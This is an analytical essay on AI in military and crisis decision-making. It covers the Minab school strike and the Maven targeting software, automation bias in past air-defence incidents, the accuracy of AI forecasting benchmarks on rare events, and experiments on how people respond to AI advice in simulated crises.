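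The error began with an old record of the school building, which had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, a fence and a separate school entrance in 2016, and people apparently playing in the yard in December 2025, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officers at CENTCOM later worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, The New York Times (2026) reported from the preliminary inquiry.

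Reports differ on how outdated the data were. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that officers used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. CNN's account fits the physical evidence better, since the fence was visible by 2016 and a football pitch by 2018.

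CNN's sources also said that two target databases carried warnings that the information needed updating before use, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Analysts had been working through the backlog, but they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most immediate threat. Fixed sites such as the one in Minab remained largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

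The most disputed question is what part AI played. Bloomberg's sources say that staff fed the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other candidates, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. These officials said some people at CENTCOM relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected that. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg it has already caught some anomalies.

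Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, blamed human error. They said analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and that a simple internet search would have found the school, which appeared even in business listings. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this error, which may be true of a system that someone had told to look. Software for comparing old and new images existed, but reviewers commonly used it only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

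The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both trace the error to a record that people should have corrected years before, and neither claims that Maven invented a military base. They disagree about whether trust in Maven made people less likely to catch the error. Bloomberg's evidence that it did comes from officials who know the internal investigation. That evidence is better informed than the speculation of the first weeks, but the officials are anonymous and the report is unpublished. Officials may also find it convenient to blame software, and Palantir has commercial reasons to defend it.

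If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff at CENTCOM showed a less obvious form of automation bias by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the data were sound. If CNN's sources are also right, other parts of the system did raise an alert, and commanders overrode it. They might also have overridden a warning from Maven. Such a warning would have helped only if someone had the time to follow it up and the authority to hold back the missile.

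Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of the team reviewed the site before the strike. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

A published report could settle some of this. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a version in April, but Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There is no sign that they have released it since.

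### Vincennes and Patriot

An older disaster in the same region is a reason not to respond to Minab simply by trusting machines less. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

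Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, came to believe that a fighter was diving towards them. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings themselves within a few minutes. Once somebody had called out "F-14", they seem to have heard what they expected. Correct advice can therefore fail if the people receiving it can't take it in quickly.

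On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software again mistook an aircraft for a missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later criticised the largely automatic operation of the system, in which crews had learned to trust the software.

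The base rate should have made those crews suspicious, because allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion and Iraq fired very few missiles. But a crew can't easily reason about rates when it has one minute and could be killed if the missile is real.

| Case | What the system had or reported | What people did | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct data on a civilian aircraft | Rejected it | A few minutes |
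| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | A friendly jet classified as a missile | Accepted it | About a minute |
| Minab, 2026 | An old military label, with warnings in other databases | Accepted the label and bypassed the warnings | Days or more |

Telling officers to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in the Patriot battery. Both crews lacked a quick way to find out whether the machine was right this time, such as a clear altitude trend on the Vincennes or a working identification signal from the Tornado. Three cases that people remember because they went wrong can't establish whether trusting the machine too much or too little is more common, but researchers have measured that in experiments.

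There was more time available at Minab than in the other two cases. The building was stationary and posed no imminent threat. Reviewers had the last day or two before the strike to check their targets, and the military had had years to correct the record.

### Does AI buy time to think?

Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that AI can make commanders' decisions both faster and better.

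In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) tested the idea on a problem much closer to a leader's. For the Carnegie Endowment, they asked a group of technology and regional experts to work through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They accept that AI could save time by sorting and combining information faster than people can, but through the exercise they found several ways it might slow a decision down.

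When the organisers offered an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military options and predicted their consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked. They would not rely on a recommendation without understanding the reasons for it, and they wanted to compare it with the views of the people in the room. AI would also give staff more material to check. In the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials recognised such a video as fake, the public might not, and the White House would have to deal with the outcry. Officials might also lose time working out whether a person or a machine was behind an adversary's move.

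Chivvis and Kavanagh write that slowness could cost a government the initiative but could also give people time to question their assumptions. An AI assistant might help by arguing against the favoured plan, or everyone might defer to the assistant. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh also suspect that the Defense Department, which has the most money, would build the best systems and so gain influence over the State Department in a crisis.

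This was a single workshop with an imaginary assistant, so it can't show how often any of these things would happen. The experts were also free to ask questions, but real officials who had used the same assistant every day for a year might have stopped asking. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect prior experience to matter a great deal.

In the Iran war, the US military seems to have used most of the time AI saved to strike faster. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, the order for such an assault left less time to finalise targets, even though Maven was preparing the lists much faster than staff used to. CNN's sources say Pentagon leaders pressed for more targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began.

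When software speeds up the preparation of target lists, commanders are likely to cut the time spent checking them. Suppose a staff needs six hours to prepare a list and two hours to check it. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, the whole job shrinks from eight hours to just over two, and checking rises from a quarter of the total time to 96%. If the commander wants the list even sooner, there is almost nothing left to cut except the checking.

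Basic checks would have been feasible. A 15-minute search of public sources for each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for about 31 people or a month's work for the one person left on CENTCOM's civilian-harm team. Given the business listings, such a search might well have found the school. Commanders could have used the saved time for verification, but they put speed and volume first.

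It is hard to know what would have happened without Maven. Planners with slower tools might have struck fewer targets on the first day and left the Minab site for later. But armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old data long before they had AI, and these planners might equally have used the same outdated list, which the military had built up over decades, and hit the school anyway.

Israel's war in Gaza gives some further support to the view that commanders set the pace. Early reports claimed that officers using Lavender, a program that searched databases for suspected fighters, had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim is probably wrong. They think Israel's use of the program reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

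### A supplier can change during a war

The time that software saves also depends on continued access to it. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven's language functions ran on Claude. In early 2026, during contract renegotiations, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" and to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by the time CSIS wrote.

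The designation was in place by the first ten days of the war, when the military was reportedly using Claude in the campaign. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on one vendor and could not easily switch to another model, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

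There is no evidence that the dispute interrupted operations in Iran. But the dispute shows that a government can lose access to a model, or have to replace it, during a conflict. Staff who had spent months learning where one model tends to go wrong would then have to start again with the next.

### From targets to decisions about war

Selecting targets is in some ways easier for AI than advising a leader on whether to go to war. The military selects targets thousands of times, the question is usually a physical one, such as what is in a building, and images taken after a strike can reveal a mistake. A leader deciding whether to go to war makes a single decision, and much of it concerns what people on the other side intend. Maven's speed at sorting targets is therefore little evidence that software can judge an adversary's intentions or predict its reaction.

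Feedback is also less reliable than it sounds. Cohen reports that by early July CENTCOM had still not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the Minab strike, and that only a handful of officers could see the findings from investigators' interviews. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In either case, officers still choosing targets in Iran had little chance to learn from the error.

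The problem of outdated records applies more readily to leaders' decisions in a crisis. Agahi cites Minab as a warning for nuclear decisions because it shows the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. A president would be further from the original data than a targeting officer and less likely to notice a label that was ten years out of date. But a president would also have senior advisers concentrating on one question, whereas CENTCOM's staff had more than 1,000 targets to get through.

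The time pressure also differed from that of a nuclear alarm. The United States chose when to attack Iran and could have left any unverified building until the second day, whereas leaders warned of an incoming missile cannot delay its arrival. The Minab case is therefore closer to crises that last hours or days, in which leaders often set their own deadlines.

Targeting software may influence the decision to go to war less directly, by making war look easier. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In his view, the software produces targets efficiently but does not address whether hitting more of them wins a war. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein's explanation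 is plausible, but leaders overestimated air power long before Maven, and no public evidence shows how much Maven's speed influenced Trump's decision to attack.

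## How well AI forecasts rare and unprecedented events

A leader considering a strike wants to know how likely the other side is to retaliate. AI systems now estimate such probabilities, and in 2026 they roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in public tournaments. But most tournament questions are about fairly ordinary events over weeks or months, such as oil prices, elections and company filings.

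### How an AI forecasting system works

Most of these systems are general language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that runs them through a research routine. Suppose the question is whether two countries with a disputed border will exchange fire in the next month. The program breaks this into smaller questions, searches for recent reports on each and discards the irrelevant ones. The model then calculates a base rate as a starting point, which is 5% if the two armies fired on each other in 6 of the last 120 months. It adjusts that figure upwards if, for example, both sides have moved artillery forward, or downwards if their foreign ministers are about to meet. The program repeats the process several times, often with different models, and takes the average or median of the answers.

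Metaculus, a forecasting website, published the instructions for its in-house bots in *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on its own tournament. Each bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

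An AI system can research a question and produce a forecast in minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The system had read 16 websites after two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five.

Many developers also stop their bots from giving extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, found that 38% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament capped their probabilities, probably because one very confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. Capping makes sense in a tournament, but if a bot never goes below 2%, a leader can't use it to tell whether the chance of a nuclear attack is 2% or one in a million.

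### Scores and standings in 2026

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a border clash and the clash happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

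The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench. It includes "dataset" questions, which software generates from data such as share prices and conflict events, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms where people bet on or estimate the chances of real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on market questions, though only slightly. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

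This comparison uses little data from human forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores and found that they rest on forecasts made by 39 superforecasters on a single day in July 2024, and that 57 market questions have resolved since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

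Dominus also points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index on which constant guesses of 50% earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. On market questions, superforecasters scored 75.6 in August and Cassi's system scored 76.6, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did demonstrably worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after Dominus adjusted for the number of tests.

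Metaculus's tournament is a cleaner test because it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave it 79% and the professionals 80%, the bots would score about −1.3. The bots' average score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, their average was −20, which is about what they would score by giving the actual outcome 65% when the professionals gave it 80%. Metaculus reports that the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, although many of the bots' wins were larger.

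On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and beat four well-funded start-ups. Anyone can enter the Cup, so the humans it beat were not necessarily the world's best.

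Systems designed to predict war have a less impressive record. In a prediction challenge run by VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project, 13 research teams forecast how many people would die in state-based conflicts each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that Conflictology, a simple benchmark based on past death tolls, was ahead of all the teams' more elaborate models in February 2025.

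| Test | Questions | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions | Yes-or-no questions from prediction platforms | Resolved questions skew short | Cassi 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 99 yes-or-no, numeric and multiple-choice questions | Up to about four months | Bots behind by 1.25 points, within the margin of error |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Public events of many kinds | Four months | AIs first, second and fifth |
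| VIEWS challenge | Conflict deaths by country and smaller area | Monthly for a year | Simple benchmark ahead in February 2025 |

Conflictology could do well because wars tend to continue where they are already being fought. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another conflict model, reports that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), on one of the challenge's stronger entries, reports that the model flags higher risk near active fighting but can't reliably identify exactly where people will die. A leader in a crisis more often needs to know whether a new war is about to begin. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that a model trained to minimise its overall error is unlikely to predict a new war, because new wars are so rare that false alarms would add more error than the occasional correct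 prediction would remove.

### Why a good score says little about a 1% risk

Two forecasters could each give a 1% chance to every event on their own long list of dangerous events, yet differ in accuracy. If 1% of the events on the first forecaster's list occur, that forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If 3% of the events on the second forecaster's list occur, the real danger is three times what that forecaster claimed. A leader would want to know which kind of forecaster is advising them.

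After 100 questions, the expected number of events is one for the good forecaster and three for the bad one, a difference that luck could easily hide. After 300 questions, the expected numbers are three and nine. An examiner who then failed any forecaster with seven or more events would wrongly fail the good one about 3% of the time and catch the bad one about 80% of the time. So it takes about 300 resolved questions, all of them about 1% risks, to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The whole spring tournament at Metaculus had 297 scored questions, on subjects from elections to aircraft deliveries.

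Average Brier scores hardly reflect this error. When events happen 3% of the time, a forecaster who says 3% can expect a score of 0.0291, and one who says 1% can expect 0.0295, a difference of 0.0004. The superforecasters beat the market price by over 40 times as much, 0.0173, on their 57 questions. That margin was barely large enough to rule out luck. It would take well over 1,000 questions to establish from Brier scores alone that the 3% forecaster was better.

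Logarithmic scores like Metaculus's penalise the error more heavily. A forecaster who says 1% scores about 110 points less than one who says 3% whenever an event occurs, and two points more whenever it doesn't. If 3% is correct, the average loss is 1.3 points per question. The professionals' lead over the bots in spring was about that size, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero over 99 questions. A threefold underestimate of danger could therefore have gone undetected in the tournament.

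Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which countries will go to war. If 1% of countries go to war each year, someone who gives every country a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that tournament questions also reflect what competitive forecasters find interesting, and that there is little evidence that success on them carries over to other forecasts.

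### Events without a reference class

A base rate requires a set of comparable past cases, known as a reference class. Suppose an adviser must estimate the chance that a nuclear power will retaliate with force after a cyberattack on its warning satellites. The adviser could count past cyberattacks on infrastructure, very few of which led to armed retaliation, or physical attacks on a state's nuclear forces, of which there are only a handful. The estimate depends largely on which class the adviser chooses, and the adviser can't use data to determine which one is right.

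AI progress has tested how well forecasters handle unprecedented change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Perhaps the usual method of starting from history and adjusting slightly fails when conditions change quickly. Some experts suspect bad luck instead, since 5% events happen and forecasts about AI tend to go wrong together. If the method is at fault, it could also fail in a crisis that breaks with past behaviour.

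In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues that AI has time to split a new question into parts and find historical rates for almost all of them, where a person would have to guess. This probably helps, but small errors in the estimates for each part multiply. If an escalation requires five steps and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 8%.

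### Forecasts within hours, on secret information

AI forecasters are fast enough for many crises. The start-up FutureSearch needs about ten minutes and a few dollars for a forecast, according to the Hindustan Times, while a team of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. But the AI forecasters got their scores using public information. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without its search tool. Dominus found that ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions when given the market price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than guessing 50% every time.

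In the first hours of a secret crisis, there may be no news reports and no market. A government could connect a forecasting system to intelligence reports instead. The start-up Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, but the article does not say whether that work involved secret reports, and no scores from it are public.

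Short horizons also make a forecaster look better than it is. Almost every six-hour period passes without a war breaking out, so a system that always predicted peace for the next six hours would be right thousands of times in a row and then fail when a war began. Rarity had a similar effect in the missile-warning calculation, where a high detection rate still produced mostly false alarms.

### Forecasts that depend on the leader's choice

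The answer to "If we strike, will they retaliate?" is a conditional forecast. It can be scored only if the leader strikes, because otherwise nobody finds out what the enemy would have done. Even after a strike, nobody finds out whether waiting would have kept the peace.

The forecasts that do get scored can also mislead, because leaders act on advice. Suppose the true chance that an enemy retaliates against a strike is 30% in each of a series of crises, and the adviser says 10% in half of them and 50% in the other half. A cautious leader strikes only when the adviser says 10%. The enemy retaliates in 30% of those cases, so the adviser seems to underestimate the risk. The 50% forecasts were too high by the same amount, but they can't be scored because the leader didn't strike.

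A conditional forecast can also be mistaken for an estimate of cause and effect. Governments often strike when they already expect an attack, so the answer to "If we strike, how likely is war?" may be high because war was already likely. The leader needs to know how much the strike would add to the danger. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI could approach this question by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the leader's choice. At least one company is trying something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

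The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seem to have misunderstood the task in some way. The institute's experts now expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what would have happened instead. However, a computer opponent may have little in common with a frightened government.

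### The Iran memo and hindsight leakage

Researchers often backtest an AI, giving it old information and asking it to "predict" events that have already happened, so that they don't have to wait for real outcomes. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes an informal backtest by Alex de Waal, who leads two of the foundation's research programmes, after the war with Iran had begun. He asked Claude to write a memo to the president on the possible outcomes of joining an Israeli attack that would start by assassinating Iran's Supreme Leader. Claude was to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier, at least two days before the first strikes.

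Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. The memo put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10–15%, a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and a stalemate with hardliners in control at 35–45%. It gave no probability for a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, which it described as too speculative. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz. Iran later attacked shipping there, so in retrospect the memo looks like good advice.

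De Waal checked that all the sources were dated 26 February or earlier, but this can't rule out hindsight leakage, in which knowledge of the outcome influences a forecast. Claude may have been trained on text about the war, and de Waal doesn't say which version he used or when its training data ended. The search could also have leaked information. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search engine whose rankings reflect later events can favor the old articles that turned out to matter.

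The prompt also contained clues about what happened. It specified the attack's opening move, whereas an adviser in February might have had to consider several plans. The request itself suggested that the war had happened, because people rarely ask for a memo about a war that didn't. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting datasets. If someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026.

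Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't fully stop it from using what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from Metaculus tournaments, telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions were resolved before any of the models' training ended, and others were resolved later. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but 52% of the gap remained overall, and two-thirds remained in politics and geopolitics.

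Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were simply harder by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. Over 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no visible reference to later events, so a careful reading of Claude's memo would not have shown whether it drew on knowledge of them.

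*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and basing the forecast only on claims that pass. This should catch explicit use of later facts. It is less certain to remove unstated knowledge of later events that affects how much weight the model gives to each permitted fact.

If de Waal had requested the same memo on 26 February, hindsight could not have influenced it. The ForecastBench and Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the events. Even then, one memo would have been weak evidence. Its two most likely scenarios, which had a combined probability of 75–95%, overlap so much that most long and inconclusive wars would fit one or the other. The memo also suggested weighing covert sabotage and sanctions against an attack, but that alternative was not tried, so its outcome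 is unknown.

### Human advisers have the same problem

It would be unfair to reject AI forecasts for lacking a record that no human adviser has. No general or diplomat has lived through 300 comparable crises, and human advisers don't see the results of the options a leader rejects either. They can't be tested on past crises at all, because they can't forget how those crises ended.

Some people forecast better than others. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Good Judgment argues that its forecasters also resist overreacting to dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The superforecasters hardly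 changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment chose that example itself, but such steadiness would be valuable in a crisis.

Subject knowledge may improve forecasts less than leaders assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 superforecasters and domain experts on questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These were near-term questions, and 38 is far too few to show which group judges a 1% risk better.

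A leader with an hour to decide will usually be choosing between an AI system and whichever officials are available, not between AI and a team of superforecasters. Most officials have never had their forecasts scored. An AI with a good record may well be the better guide on questions that resemble those in forecasting tournaments, such as how closing a strait would affect oil prices over the next month. But neither AI systems nor officials have a record that would justify much confidence in their estimates of the chance that an enemy will respond to a strike with nuclear weapons.

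## Experiments on people who receive AI advice in a simulated crisis

A leader can ignore a correct AI estimate or act on a wrong one, so the effect of AI advice depends partly on how the leader responds to it. Researchers have tested such responses in simulated crises with members of the public, military cadets and security professionals, but not with heads of government.

### A false launch warning from a trusted AI

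The experiment that most resembles a nuclear alarm comes from an undergraduate thesis. Its 113 participants worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. The indicators ranged from reassuring ones, such as "no abnormalities", to alarming ones, such as a sudden near-silence in communications, which might mean that commanders had switched to secret channels before an attack.

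One group had only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the experimenter had set the assessments. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the groups with AI saw it get all four crises roughly right. The other saw it make one bad mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

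In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially worrying, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Like Petrov in 1983, participants had to choose between a computer's warning and their own reading of the evidence. Of the people who had only seen the AI succeed, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of people without AI and 9.1% of people who had seen it fail once.

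These percentages are consistent with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 launched. The main result therefore depends on the decisions of about eight people, and the true effect could plausibly be from 5 to 40 percentage points.

The size of the effect may also depend on the number the AI gave. Across the five crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. The AI's estimate of 67% was only slightly higher, so participants who moved their own estimates part of the way towards it would usually have stayed below their own threshold for launching. An AI that gave 95% might have persuaded many more participants to launch.

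Seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back to roughly what it was without AI. The failure may have cured participants' automation bias, or they may have stopped paying attention to the AI. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the AI's last warning was false for everyone. If the attack had been real, the same people might have dismissed a correct warning. The AI also exaggerated a danger both times, so seeing the first failure might not have prepared participants for an AI that gave no warning of a real attack.

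The result agrees with earlier research. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone who runs a warning system, because the operators of a very reliable one rarely see it fail. People may also read too much into a short run of correct advice. An AI that is right 70% of the time has about a one in four chance of being right in four crises in a row.

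The participants were not much like military commanders. Their average age was 27, and 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. But the experiment's most serious weakness is that nobody received the same advice from a human. Participants might have followed a general who said 67% just as readily, in which case the experiment measured trust in a good adviser rather than a bias towards machines. Some of that trust was arguably reasonable, because participants had about four seconds to read each indicator and could well suspect that the AI had noticed something they had missed.

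### Human and machine advisers compared

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did compare human and AI advisers, though on a much simpler task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

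In most of these rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Among people who had got every practice round right, the rates were about 24% for a well-tested human, 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for an AI in training. Participants in the launch experiment might therefore have followed a human adviser with a perfect record at least as often as they followed the AI.

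A weakness specific to the aircraft task is that most people were bad at it. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, even without a time limit. Someone who is only guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so changing an answer in this experiment is a sign of deference but not necessarily of poor judgement.

### Who resists wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a picture guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

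Those percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the totals seem to include the rounds in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easy rounds should have included AI advice, right or wrong, which is very close to the total of 516. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, so the cadets did better by this measure too.

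Some of these people may have changed their minds for reasons other than the advice. Participants could revise their answers only in rounds with advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have switched after reconsidering without it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but accept that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who know the answer have good reason to stick to it. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Someone who guessed every time would get four or five right almost 20% of the time.

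The cadets were also 72% male and studied at one American institution, while the civilians were 43% male and came from nine countries. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed enough by 2025 to matter, but offer little evidence.

It is also unclear whether knowing about AI protects people from its mistakes. In the nine-country study, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months could be more credulous than a minister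 who has never used one.

The evidence for the top of that curve is thin because only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions on AI correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, a person's background in AI made no detectable difference. But they had only 870 such rounds, so they could have missed a modest effect.

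### How often people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, which would make algorithm aversion the bigger problem.

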